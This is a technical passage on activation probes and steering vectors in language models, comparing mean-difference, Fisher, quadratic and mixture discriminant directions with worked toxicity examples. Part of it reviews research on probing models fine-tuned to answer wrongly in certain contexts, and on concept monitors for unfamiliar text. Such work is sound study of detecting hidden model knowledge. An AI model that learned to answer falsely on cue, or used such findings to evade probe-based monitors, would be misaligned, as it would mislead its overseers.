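where s̄ is the average variance across coordinates and λ lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest, so the inverse exists and no direction gets an enormous weight merely because the sample shows little variation along it. With λ = 0 we get the Fisher direction, and with λ = 1 we get δ. If the variances along two axes are 100 and 1, a λ of 0.1 changes them to about 95 and 6. The condition number falls from 100 to 16, and the guaranteed cosine with δ rises from 0.20 to 0.47. The price is that the probe cancels less of the correlated noise. Researchers can choose λ by measuring detection on held-out examples, but the value that detects best need not steer best.

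### Detection experiments

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used both directions to classify statements as true or false with older Llama 2 models. When the training and test statements came from the same dataset, they corrected the probe's direction from δ to S⁻¹δ. When the test statements came from a different dataset, they used δ itself, because the correction depends on a covariance that may not hold for the new dataset. They also proved that logistic regression, given unlimited data, finds the Fisher direction when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances.

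On new datasets, δ was about as accurate as logistic regression for the 13B and 70B models and less accurate for the 7B model. We can't infer from this how the corrected probe, S⁻¹δ, would have transferred, because Marks and Tegmark did not use it on those datasets.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes could pick out the correct answers to Bob's hard questions. They scored each probe by the share it recovered of the AUC gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels (0.53) and one trained on the correct labels in Alice's contexts (0.87).

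| Probe | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions | Alice's to Bob's questions, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fisher direction | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The Fisher direction came last on both tests, but on the harder one it trailed δ by only about 0.03 AUC. Some of that gap may come from estimation noise, since each probe had at most 4,000 training examples and the 7B Llama model has 4,096 dimensions. Mallen and colleagues also report that δ performed relatively poorly on questions like those used for training. This fits the theory, because correcting for covariance should help most when the test data vary in the same way as the training data.

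More recent results on medical questions are similar, although they concern logistic regression rather than the Fisher direction. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained logistic regression and mean-difference probes on the same data and tested them on several styles of writing. The two probes differed little in most styles, but in the style labelled "note" the mean difference was better on all four models, by an average of 0.07 in AUC. In-distribution accuracy alone is therefore not a sufficient basis for choosing a concept direction for a monitor that will be used on unfamiliar text.

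### Steering experiments

Marks and Tegmark also added their vectors to the activations of statements about Spanish words, to make the model treat false statements as true or true statements as false. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model responded to the altered statement as it would to an unaltered statement with the opposite truth value. With directions trained on statements about cities, the false-to-true effect in the 13B model was 0.77 for δ and 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70B model the effects were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Across all the truth datasets used for training, δ had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

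Differences in the length of the push may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. A direction at an angle θ to δ therefore gets a push of length |δ| cos θ, so any direction other than δ gets a shorter push.

Mallen and colleagues tested the Fisher direction itself by reflecting activations across the plane perpendicular to each probe's direction. Reflecting along δ changed the models' answers much more than reflecting along the Fisher or logistic direction, though the effects were erratic in early layers. We would expect δ to have the larger effect, because reflecting along it swaps the two class means when the plane passes midway between them. Reflecting along a Fisher direction that has a cosine of 0.2 with δ would leave 92% of the difference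 between the means along δ.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* includes a newer test that scales the vectors to equal length. Adding δ changed the target behaviour more than adding the Fisher direction did in both models tested, slightly in one and clearly in the other. Removing each activation's component along the Fisher direction had almost no effect. A low cosine between the Fisher direction and δ would produce this result too, since at a cosine of 0.2, removing the component of δ along the Fisher direction leaves 98% of δ's length.

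The paper suggests that the Fisher direction did worse because estimating its covariance takes many more samples. Its main setup for this task uses 128 examples per class, and it stabilised the inverse by adding only 0.0001 to each variance. With so little shrinkage, the result depends heavily on directions in which a small sample happens not to vary. The test is good evidence against steering with a poorly estimated Fisher direction, but weaker evidence against steering with a well-estimated one. However, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering works better along directions close to δ, which makes it less likely that better estimation would reverse the result.

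The main result in favour of Fisher directions comes from DynaSteer, which steers a model's reasoning towards correct answers (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Search for Truth from Reasoning*). It computes S⁻¹δ separately for each cluster of reasoning steps and for selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A head's output typically has about 128 numbers, so its covariance is far easier to estimate than a whole layer's. When the model seems uncertain about a sentence, DynaSteer discards it and steers the model as it writes a replacement.

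Wang and colleagues replaced the Fisher directions with mean differences in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and scores fell on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No steering | Mean difference | Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.6% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
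| HumanEval+ (coding) | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 50.3% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

The differences are modest. On AMC23, for example, five percentage points is two problems out of 40. But the Fisher direction does better in every comparison, on two coding benchmarks as well as on the mathematics it was fitted to.

Still, DynaSteer's results don't show that the Fisher direction is a better vector to add, because DynaSteer also uses it to set the steering strength, based on how far each activation falls short of the average for correct reasoning. With the mean difference, reasoning that was already correct was steered 39% as strongly as incorrect reasoning. The Fisher direction reduced this unwanted steering, so the gain may come from better detection of incorrect reasoning. One could test this by setting the strength with the Fisher direction S⁻¹δ but steering along the mean difference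 δ, as LEACE does for erasure, and comparing the results with DynaSteer's.

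## Classes with unequal covariances

The Fisher direction S⁻¹δ gives the best possible probe when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. A class made of several subclasses is often more spread out than the class it is compared with. In the toxicity example, the toxic class has variances of 5 and 7.4 along the two axes, while neutral comments have a variance of 1 along both. Statisticians call classes with unequal covariances heteroscedastic.

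### The quadratic rule

Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariances of the positive and negative classes. If both classes are Gaussian, the best score is still the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, which is now

½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ₋⁻¹(x − μ₋) − ½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ₊⁻¹(x − μ₊) + ½ log(|Σ₋| / |Σ₊|)

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The first two terms compare how far x lies from each class mean, measured in that class's own standard deviations. The terms quadratic in x no longer cancel, so the boundary between the classes is usually a curve such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. It can also be a pair of straight lines, as *On Optimal Pairwise Linear Classifiers for Normal Distributions* points out.

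Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2017), in *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis*, note that a linear rule is often preferable to a quadratic one even when the covariances differ, because it is faster and less prone to overfitting. A linear rule also has a single direction that a researcher can try for steering, whereas the direction in which a quadratic score increases fastest changes from point to point.

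### The best linear rule

Suppose a probe scores activations along w. The scores have variance σ₊² = wᵀΣ₊w in the positive class and σ₋² = wᵀΣ₋w in the negative class. Place the threshold z₋ standard deviations above the average negative score, so that z₋ = 2.33 allows 1% false positives. The average positive score then lies above the threshold by

z₊ = (wᵀδ − z₋σ₋) / σ₊

standard deviations of the positive scores. The detection rate rises with z₊, so we look for the w that maximises it. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

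(z₊/σ₊) Σ₊w + (z₋/σ₋) Σ₋w = δ

and therefore

w = (t₊Σ₊ + t₋Σ₋)⁻¹δ, with t₊ = z₊/σ₊ and t₋ = z₋/σ₋

Anderson and Bahadur (1962) studied this rule in *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*. They identified all the admissible linear rules. A linear rule is admissible in their sense, which differs from Belrose's, if no other linear rule lowers one error rate without raising the other. With equal covariances, the formula reduces to the Fisher direction. Otherwise the weights t₊ and t₋ depend on w, so finding w requires a numerical search.

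The best direction also depends on the false-positive rate. Suppose δ = (4, 4), the positives have variances 1 and 9 along the two axes, and the negatives have variances 9 and 1. The average of the two covariance matrices gives a variance of 5 in every direction, so the Fisher direction is parallel to δ, and a probe along it detects 58% of the positives at a 1% false-positive rate. The best linear rule at the same false-positive rate puts about eight times as much weight on Σ₋ as on Σ₊. Its direction is roughly (0.23, 1), which mostly avoids the first axis, where the negatives vary more, and it detects 76% of the positives.

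One of the weights can be negative. If the classes are poorly separated and the false-positive limit is strict, the threshold lies above the average positive score, so t₊ < 0. The rule then favours directions in which the positives vary a lot, because only their upper tail crosses the threshold. Gyamfi and colleagues warn that a common search procedure considers only non-negative weights and can miss the best rule when one class is much larger than the other.

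For the toxicity example, the next table shows the share of each subclass that each rule detects when it flags 1% of neutral comments. The rules treat the whole toxic class as one Gaussian.

| Rule | Insults | Identity attacks | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Fisher direction | 98.6% | 68% | 27% |
| Anderson and Bahadur's direction | 99.2% | 87% | 15% |
| Quadratic rule | 99.4% | above 99.9% | 85% |

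The linear rules detect more threats only by detecting fewer identity attacks, which lie on the opposite side of the insults from the threats. The quadratic rule detects most examples in every subclass, even though it was fitted without subclass labels.

### When the means coincide

Suppose half the positives lie around +6 on one axis and half around −6, each half with variance 1, while the negatives lie around 0 with variance 1. The classes are identical along every other axis. Both means are zero, so δ = 0.

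The Fisher direction S⁻¹δ is then zero, and so is (t₊Σ₊ + t₋Σ₋)⁻¹δ whenever the inverse exists. *GO-LDA* (Liu, Cai and Niranjan, 2023) finds a sequence of orthogonal directions for two classes, each maximising Fisher's ratio, but extracting more directions doesn't help here because the numerator (wᵀδ)² is zero for every w. By the *LEACE* theorem, logistic regression fails too, even though it doesn't compute class means.

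In practice, sampling noise would hide the problem. If we estimate δ from 128 examples of each class in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 along the other axes, the estimate is about 8 units long, but its component along the relevant axis is only about half a unit. The estimate looks like an ordinary concept direction, but its AUC on new examples is close to 0.5.

Even the correct axis has an AUC of 0.5, because half the positives score above the negatives and half below. A single threshold at 2.33 would catch the group at +6 and miss the group at −6. The quadratic rule flags any activation more than 2.58 from zero in either direction, and catches 99.97% of the positives. This works because the positive class has variance 1 + 6² = 37 along this axis, compared with 1 for the negatives.

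### The Chernoff criterion

In high dimensions, we first have to find the axis. Peng, Seetharaman and colleagues, in *Chernoff Dimensionality Reduction*, describe Fisher's criterion as incapable of handling unequal covariances. Marco Loog and Robert Duin proposed an extension in 2004, based on the Chernoff distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For classes of equal size, the method works as follows:

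1. Multiply all activations by S^{−1/2}, where S is the average of Σ₊ and Σ₋. Call the rescaled mean difference δ̃ and the rescaled class covariances A₊ and A₋. These now average to the identity matrix.
2. Compute C = δ̃δ̃ᵀ − 2(log A₊ + log A₋). The logarithm of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue by its logarithm.
3. Take the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, and multiply them by S^{−1/2} to get directions for scoring the original activations.

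If the covariances are equal, both logarithms vanish and only Fisher's direction is left. In the ±6 example, the average variance on the important axis is 19. Dividing by this average gives class variances of 37/19 = 1.95 and 1/19 = 0.05, whose logarithms add up to −2.28. The eigenvalue of C is therefore 4.56 on that axis and zero on all the others. To get the same eigenvalue from a difference in means, the means would have to be 2.1 standard deviations apart.

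The criterion may therefore rank a difference in variance above a useful difference in means. That ranking is reasonable if a quadratic rule will use the chosen coordinates, but a single threshold on the top coordinate could perform no better than chance, as it does here.

### Sliced average variance estimation

Cook and Weisberg (1991) proposed another method in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, a comment on a paper by Ker-Chau Li. Li's method, sliced inverse regression, divides the data into slices by response value and finds directions in which the slice means differ. For a two-class label, the slices are the classes and the method gives Fisher's direction. Li's method fails when the response depends symmetrically on a coordinate, because the slice means are then equal.

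Cook and Weisberg's alternative, sliced average variance estimation or SAVE, uses the covariance within each slice. For two classes of equal size:

1. Standardise all the activations together, so that the combined data have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance.
2. Compute the covariance of each class in these coordinates, V₊ and V₋.
3. Compute M = ½[(I − V₊)² + (I − V₋)²]. Squaring prevents a wide class and a narrow one from cancelling out.
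4. Take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and convert them back to the original coordinates as before.

In the ±6 example, the combined variance on the important axis is 19, so the standardised class variances are again 1.95 and 0.05. Each differs from 1 by 0.95, which gives M a value of 0.90 on that axis and zero elsewhere.

Cook and Weisberg tried both methods on 120 simulated points in two dimensions, with a response that was the square of a linear score. When the dependence was symmetric, sliced inverse regression missed the true direction by 88 degrees and SAVE missed it by 0.7. When they shifted the score by one standard deviation before squaring it, the errors were 4.2 and 1.3 degrees. The test was easy because the response had no noise and there were only two coordinates.

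SAVE also finds mean differences, because a gap between the class means makes the combined variance larger than the variance within each class. But it is much less sensitive to small differences, and a separation of 1 standard deviation gives M a value of only 0.04. *Directional regression* presents a later method that outperformed existing ones in simulations across a wide range of models.

Li and Zhu (2007), in *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation*, state two further conditions that SAVE's theory places on the irrelevant coordinates. Given the relevant coordinates, the expected values of the irrelevant ones must be linear in them, and the covariance of the irrelevant ones must be constant. Suppose that a second coordinate varies more when the first is far from zero, in the same way for both classes. In the ±6 example, its variance would differ between the classes, so SAVE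 would select it too, even though it adds no information about the label once the first coordinate is known.

### How much data the comparison needs

Li and Zhu prove that, for a response with finitely many values, such as a class label, SAVE's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. For a continuous response, SAVE may never converge if each slice holds a fixed number of points, whereas sliced inverse regression can converge with only two points per slice. Class labels are therefore the favourable case, but the proof assumes a fixed number of dimensions, so we can infer little from it about SAVE's error in 4,096 dimensions.

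With 128 examples of each class, the sample covariance of each class is zero in most directions, so the Chernoff criterion requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. SAVE can run on the directions in which the combined sample varies, but it gives nearly all of them the same value, 1, because almost every one reflects variation in just one class.

Noise remains a problem even with much more data. With 8,192 examples of each class and identical true covariances, random-matrix theory predicts that M would still have eigenvalues up to about 0.75. The ±6 axis, at 0.90, would probably stand out. An axis on which one class has four times the variance of the other would be hard to find, because its true eigenvalue is only 0.36. Researchers can first reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components, but this discards any relevant direction in which the combined variance is small.

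Cook and Weisberg suggest checking the result by shuffling the labels, repeating the analysis perhaps 99 times, and counting how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one. This guards against noise but not against a badly matched dataset. If the toxic comments came from 50 forums and the neutral ones from a single forum, both methods could find directions for forum topics, and those directions would pass the shuffling test because the topics really do differ between the two classes.

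### One wide group or several narrow ones

The variance of 37 in the ±6 example is an instance of a general formula. A class made of subclasses with weights p_k, means μ_k and covariances Σ_k has covariance

Σ₊ = Σ p_k Σ_k + Σ p_k (μ_k − μ₊)(μ_k − μ₊)ᵀ

The covariance of a multimodal class is the average covariance within its subclasses plus the covariance of the subclass means. With K subclasses, the second term adds variance in at most K − 1 dimensions, so methods that compare covariances can find subclasses without being given their labels.

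But a single wide group with the same mean and covariance, like the tilted ellipse in the toxicity example, gives the same result. The quadratic rule is also the same for both, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detects 99.97% of the two groups at ±6 and only 67% of a single Gaussian with variance 37, much of which overlaps the negatives.

### Steering between classes of different shapes

Optimal transport gives the counterpart for steering. It looks for the map that turns one distribution into another while moving points the smallest mean squared distance. Abdullaev and colleagues give the solution for two Gaussians:

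T(x) = μ₊ + A(x − μ₋), where A = Σ₋^{−1/2}(Σ₋^{1/2}Σ₊Σ₋^{1/2})^{1/2}Σ₋^{−1/2}

A is the positive definite matrix for which AΣ₋A = Σ₊. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity and T(x) = x + δ, the usual steering edit. Otherwise A also stretches or shrinks the cloud along a set of perpendicular axes, which changes the direction of any displacement from the mean that doesn't lie along one of them.

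We use the reverse map, T⁻¹(x) = μ₋ + A⁻¹(x − μ₊), to make toxic text less toxic. The table shows how far each toxic subclass mean ends up from the neutral mean in the running example.

| Subclass | Before steering | Subtracting δ | Reverse transport map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Identity attacks | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Threats | 4.0 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

The map works well here because each subclass adds to the variance in its own direction, and the map shrinks directions of high variance. The effect is weaker for rare subclasses, which add less variance. A subclass with share p of its class can end up as far as √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the negative mean. This limit is 2 for a share of 20% and almost 10 for a share of 1%.

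Adding a multimodal concept works less well than removing it. In the ±6 example, the map from negatives to positives multiplies the coordinate by √37 ≈ 6.1. This gives the negatives the right variance but doesn't split them into two groups. After steering, 38% of them lie within 3 units of zero, compared with 0.1% of the real positives. Moving the negatives into the two groups requires a map that treats the groups separately.

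The experimental evidence for matching spreads as well as means is mixed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) compared mean-difference steering with Linear-AcT, which fits a shift and a stretch to each coordinate separately. On personality traits, Linear-AcT did better on two of three models, by 7.7 and 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly worse on the third. On emotions, it did worse on all three, by 9 to 27 points. Linear-AcT ignores correlations between coordinates and edits several layers, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the full Gaussian map.

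### Contrastive covariance subspaces

Xenos and colleagues use covariances for a different purpose, to remove unwanted components from a steering vector. Their method needs examples of several concepts. It computes each concept's displacement δ_c from the average of all the concept means, and its scatter S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, which counts both the variation within the concept and its displacement. For a target concept t, it then forms

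A_t = S_t − r · (average scatter of the other concepts)

where r controls how strongly the method penalises directions in which the other concepts vary. It takes the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues, 32 in the default setting, and projects δ_t onto the subspace they span. The projected vector is the steering direction. This resembles the difference-of-covariances method that Cook and Lee study in *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression*. Neither A_t nor the projection involves inverting a covariance matrix, so the method can run with fewer examples than dimensions, though Xenos and colleagues warn that very small samples give poor scatter estimates.

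They tested the method on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, using topic imbalance as the nuisance. They grouped the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, then built one dataset with natural topic proportions and another with about 90% of its examples from one topic. Steering with the unprojected δ_t scored 0.565 on the first dataset and 0.306 on the second, where its cosine with the topic direction was 0.85. With the projection, the cosine fell to 0.07 and the score was 0.543, a loss of 12% compared with the balanced data. Removing the topic direction directly, which requires topic labels, scored 0.583.

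This is good evidence that the projection can remove a nuisance shared with other concepts, but the formula does not protect against one found only in the target's examples. If every example of the target were a bulleted list and no other concept's were, the direction for lists would have high target scatter and low scatter elsewhere, so the method would tend to keep it.

In the main experiments, the method beat every other activation-steering method on all 12 combinations of model and task. With k and r fixed instead of tuned, it still beat them all on 10 of the 12. Explicit prompting did better than the method on AxBench.

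The projection can only remove parts of δ_t, so it cannot recover a direction that the mean displacement lacks. In the ±6 example, with the negatives as the only other class, the subspace would contain the important axis, but the steering vector would still be zero.

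## Mixture discriminant analysis for classes made of subclasses

The quadratic rule fits one wide Gaussian to the toxic class, and that Gaussian also covers the empty space between the subclasses. Hastie and Tibshirani (1996) introduced mixture discriminant analysis for clustered classes. It gives each subclass its own Gaussian.

### Fitting the subclasses

Mixture discriminant analysis uses the mixture formula from the toxicity example for each class, but all the subclasses of both classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which keeps the number of parameters down. The researcher has to choose the number of subclasses in advance, as Scrucca (2018) points out in *Graphical Tools for Model-based Mixture Discriminant Analysis*.

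The labels tell us whether a comment is toxic, but not which toxic subclass it belongs to. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm fills in this missing information. It starts from a rough guess, such as the output of k-means, and alternates between two steps:

1. **Expectation.** For each example, compute the probability that it came from each subclass of its own class. For a positive example x, the probability for subclass k is r_k(x) = p_k exp(−½D_k²) / Σ_j p_j exp(−½D_j²), where D_k² = (x − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_k) is the squared distance to that subclass's mean.
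2. **Maximisation.** Treat these probabilities as fractional memberships. The new p_k is the average of r_k over the class, and the new μ_k is the average of the class's activations weighted by r_k. The new Σ is the weighted average of (x − μ_k)(x − μ_k)ᵀ over all the examples in both classes.

Suppose the current estimates place 90% of the positives around (6, 0) and 10% around (0, 6), with variance 1 in every direction. A positive activation at (2, 3) has a squared distance of 25 from the common subclass and 13 from the rare one. The rare subclass has a ninth of the common one's weight, but the difference in distance multiplies its odds by e⁶ ≈ 403, so the expectation step assigns 98% of this example to the rare subclass.

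The matrix Σ measures only the spread inside the subclasses, whereas the within-class covariance S in Fisher's method also includes the spread of the subclass means. Σ is no easier to invert than S, and it also needs shrinkage when examples are scarce.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can converge to a poor solution. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, note that EM is not guaranteed to find the best fit, and that finding it is NP-hard in general.

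Ramey (2013), in *A Brief Look at Mixture Discriminant Analysis*, tested the method on nine round clouds arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, with three non-adjacent clouds in each of three classes. Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis drew boundaries that Ramey called puzzling, while the mixture method identified the subclasses well. The linear method could not separate two of the classes because they have exactly the same mean, (0, −4/3). But the test also favored the mixture method, since the clouds shared a covariance, as the method assumes, and there were 500 points per cloud in only two dimensions. Ramey suggests that a more important question is how well the method works as the number of dimensions grows relative to the sample size.

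### More directions than classes

Fisher's method gives a single direction for two classes. To see why a mixture gives more, take one negative cloud and K positive subclasses with offsets δ_k. The ratio of the two class densities is

p₊(x)/p₋(x) = Σ p_k exp(δ_kᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₋) − ½ δ_kᵀΣ⁻¹δ_k)

The rule depends on the activation x only through the K scores δ_kᵀΣ⁻¹x, each of which is a Fisher probe that separates one subclass from the negatives. The largest term usually dominates the sum, so the rule is close to running K probes and flagging a text if any probe exceeds its own threshold. Rarer subclasses have a smaller weight p_k and so a higher threshold. Each added probe adds false positives, so the thresholds also have to rise with K.

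Scrucca gives the limit on the number of directions as the total number of subclasses minus one, compared with the number of classes minus one for linear discriminant analysis. The limit holds because M subclass means span at most M − 1 dimensions, and there are fewer directions if the means lie on a line or a plane. Moving an activation without changing the relevant scores multiplies every subclass density by the same factor, because the subclasses share Σ, and this factor cancels from the ratio. R Documentation's *MDAModel* lists the M − 1 limit as the default in one software package, along with three subclasses per class, which gives five directions for a two-class problem.

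In the toxicity example, the mixture rule with the true parameters detects 99% of insults, over 99% of identity attacks and 93% of threats at a 1% false-positive rate. The Fisher direction detects 27% of threats, and the quadratic rule detects 85%.

### Subclass discriminant analysis

Zhu and Martinez (2006), in *Subclass discriminant analysis*, reach similar directions without EM. Their method keeps Fisher's approach of comparing two matrices, but the matrix for differences between means uses subclass means:

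Σ_B = Σ_i Σ_j π_i π_j (μ_i − μ_j)(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ

Here i runs over the positive subclasses, j over the negative ones, and π is a subclass's share of the whole dataset. Pairs within a class don't count, so the method isn't designed to separate threats from insults. The directions are the eigenvectors of Σ_X⁻¹Σ_B with the largest eigenvalues, where Σ_X is the covariance of all the activations together.

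In the ±6 example, where half the positives lie on each side of the negatives, Fisher's numerator is zero in every direction. In subclass discriminant analysis, Σ_B is 2 · ¼ · ½ · 36 = 9 along the important axis and zero in directions orthogonal to it, so the method finds the axis if it has the right subclasses.

Subclass discriminant analysis finds directions that span the same subspace as those of mixture discriminant analysis if the subclasses are correct, the negatives form a single cluster, and all clusters share a covariance. To see this, let v = Σ_X⁻¹δ_k. Then Σv = δ_k − (Σ_X − Σ)v. Since Σ_X − Σ is a linear combination of outer products of the offsets δ_j, Σv is a linear combination of the offsets, and v is a linear combination of the vectors Σ⁻¹δ_j. The two methods can still rank the directions differently, which matters if we keep only a few. Subclass discriminant analysis also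 needs a separate classifier to turn the projected activations into a decision.

To form subclasses, the method sorts the examples of each class by their nearest neighbours and cuts the sorted list into H equal parts. This is quick, but crude when the subclasses differ in size. If 90% of the positives lie around (6, 0) and 10% around (0, 6), cutting the list in half puts only common examples in one half and both kinds in the other, whose mean is about (4.8, 1.2). The offsets of the two halves still span the right plane, but neither half isolates the rare subclass.

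To choose H, the method leaves out one example, computes the directions from the rest, and checks whether it can classify the left-out example after projection. It repeats this for every example and every candidate H, then keeps the H with the highest accuracy. Zhu and Martinez also propose a stability criterion that requires less computation and measures how much the leading eigenvectors of the two matrices conflict.

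In *On Optimizing Subclass Discriminant Analysis Using a Pre-clustering Technique*, Kim estimated that the leave-one-out test would take about 900 years on 165 photographs of 15 people if each person's photographs could be either split in two or left whole. A concept dataset has only two classes, so the same choice gives four partitions to try. The harder problem is that a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions can appear to contain subclasses by chance.

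Kim also tested the method on 400 artificial points in two classes. One class has clusters at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), the other at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and two further coordinates are pure noise. Both classes have the same mean. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 53% accurate after projection with linear discriminant analysis and 92.5% accurate after projection with Kim's method, using two subclasses per class. The best possible accuracy is 95.5%. But the classes have opposite correlations between the first two coordinates, so a quadratic rule could reach that accuracy without subclasses.

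### A rare subclass that one direction can detect

A multimodal class does not always need several probes. Suppose that the negatives are centred on the origin, 90% of the positives on (6, 0) and 10% on (0, 6), and that every cloud is round with variance 1. The mean difference is

δ = 0.9·(6, 0) + 0.1·(0, 6) = (5.4, 0.6)

The length of δ is 5.43. Projected onto δ, the common subclass lies 6·5.4/5.43 = 5.96 standard deviations above the negatives, and the rare one only 6·0.6/5.43 = 0.66. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, so the probe misses nearly all of the rare subclass.

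The Fisher direction is proportional to S⁻¹δ, so we first compute S. The two positive subclass means differ by (6, −6), which adds 0.9·0.1·36 = 3.24 to the positive class's variance on each axis and subtracts 3.24 from the covariance. We weight the two classes equally and average the positive class's covariance matrix with that of the negatives, which is the identity. This gives S 2.62 on its diagonal and −1.62 off it. S⁻¹δ is then proportional to (15.1, 10.3), or (0.83, 0.56) at unit length. Along this direction, the common subclass lies 4.96 standard deviations above the negatives and the rare one 3.38.

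| Rule | Common subclass detected | Rare subclass detected | All positives detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | above 99.9% | 5% | 90% |
| Fisher direction | 99.6% | 85% | 98% |
| Direction (1, 1) | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Mixture rule | above 99.9% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The gap between the subclasses gives S a variance of 4.24 along (1, −1), compared with 1 along (1, 1). Fisher's method treats this extra variance like any other within-class noise, so it turns the probe away from (1, −1) and towards (1, 1), the direction both subclasses share. The mean difference still has an AUC of 0.97 over the whole positive class.

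The improvement depends on the rare subclass having a clear effect on S. The Fisher direction detects 64% of the subclass when it makes up 5% of the positives, but only 9% when it makes up 1%. Shrinking S also reduces the improvement. In a high-dimensional space where the other variances are 1, shrinking S halfway to a multiple of the identity lowers detection of the 10% subclass from 85% to 69%, and shrinking S 90% of the way lowers detection to 19%. So a researcher with few examples might get much less from the Fisher direction than the table suggests.

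The direction (1, 1) detects 97% of each subclass regardless of their shares, but finding it requires some knowledge of the subclasses. Given the true parameters, the mixture rule detects 99.8% of the rare subclass even when it makes up only 1% of the positives. With 128 positives, 1% is one or two examples, too few for any algorithm to estimate a subclass mean accurately.

The better direction helps steering much less than it helps detection. The negative mean starts at a distance of 6 from each subclass mean, and adding a multiple of (1, 1) brings it no closer than 4.24 to either. That closest point, (3, 3), is midway between the two subclasses, where the model has practically no positive examples. Adding δ brings the negative mean to within 0.85 of the common subclass mean but leaves it 7.6 from the rare one. A direction that detects the whole class well can therefore be poor for producing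 any of its subclasses.

### When one direction can detect every subclass

A single-threshold probe can work for every subclass only if some direction w puts all the subclasses on the same side of the negatives, meaning wᵀδ_k > 0 for every k. Such a direction exists exactly when the negative mean is not a weighted average of the positive subclass means.

We can also calculate how well the best direction does for the subclass it serves worst. Assume that the clouds share a covariance, and rescale the space by Σ^{−1/2} so that they are round with variance 1. Let m be the shortest vector that we can form as a weighted average of the offsets:

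m = Σ q_k δ_k, with every q_k ≥ 0 and Σ q_k = 1

For any direction w of length 1, the lowest of the separations wᵀδ_k is at most their weighted average wᵀm, which is at most |m|. Along m, every subclass has a separation of at least |m|. If one had less, moving m slightly towards that subclass's offset would make m shorter. The largest achievable value of the lowest separation is therefore |m|, and the direction that achieves it is m/|m|.

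The vector m is the mean difference we would get from a dataset with subclass shares q_k instead of p_k. In the 90/10 example, m is (3, 3), the mean difference for equal shares. If we know the subclasses, we can therefore improve the probe by reweighting the examples before averaging. The best shares depend on the lengths of the offsets and the angles between them, so they are not always equal.

A positive |m| may still be too small to be useful. At a 1% false-positive rate, detecting 90% of every subclass requires |m| to be about 3.6. For K orthogonal offsets of length r, |m| is r/√K, so offsets of length 6 are long enough for two subclasses but not for three. In 4,096 dimensions, a handful of estimated offsets will almost never have a weighted average of exactly zero, so some direction will nearly always put them all on the positive side, but it may detect few members of each subclass.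 For example, with offsets of (6, 0.5) and (−6, 0.5), the direction (0, 1) puts both on the positive side but detects only 3% of each subclass.

The toxicity example falls between these cases. The shortest weighted average of its offsets lies on the line between threats and identity attacks and has length 2.12. Along the corresponding direction, (8, 5), a probe detects 97% of insults but only 42% of threats and 42% of identity attacks. No other single direction raises both of the lower rates above 42%. The mixture rule detects at least 93% of every subclass, which is a good argument for using several directions here.

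### Negatives between two positive subclasses

No direction satisfies the condition if the negatives lie between two positive subclasses, as in the ±6 example.

Bolatov and colleagues study this arrangement with unequal subclasses. Their motivating example is film reviews, each scored by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Favourable reviews have positive scores and most unfavourable ones have negative scores, but a few unfavourable reviews contain many positive phrases, such as one that promises much and then calls the film a monumental achievement in ineptitude. Their model places the favourable reviews in one cloud centred at μ. It splits the unfavourable reviews into two clouds, with a share p centred at −μ and the remaining 1 − p at 3μ. Every cloud is round with standard deviation σ, and the two classes are equally common.

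To detect unfavourable reviews, we make them the positive class. Their two subclasses then have offsets −2μ and 2μ, and the mean difference is (2 − 4p)μ. For p = 0.9 this is −1.6μ, a fairly long vector that points directly away from the rare subclass. With |μ| = 2σ, a probe along this vector detects 95% of the common subclass at a 1% false-positive rate and essentially none of the rare one. The rare subclass has an AUC of 0.002, so the probe ranks its members among the most favourable reviews.

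Bolatov and colleagues derive the error rate of linear discriminant analysis when the parameters are known:

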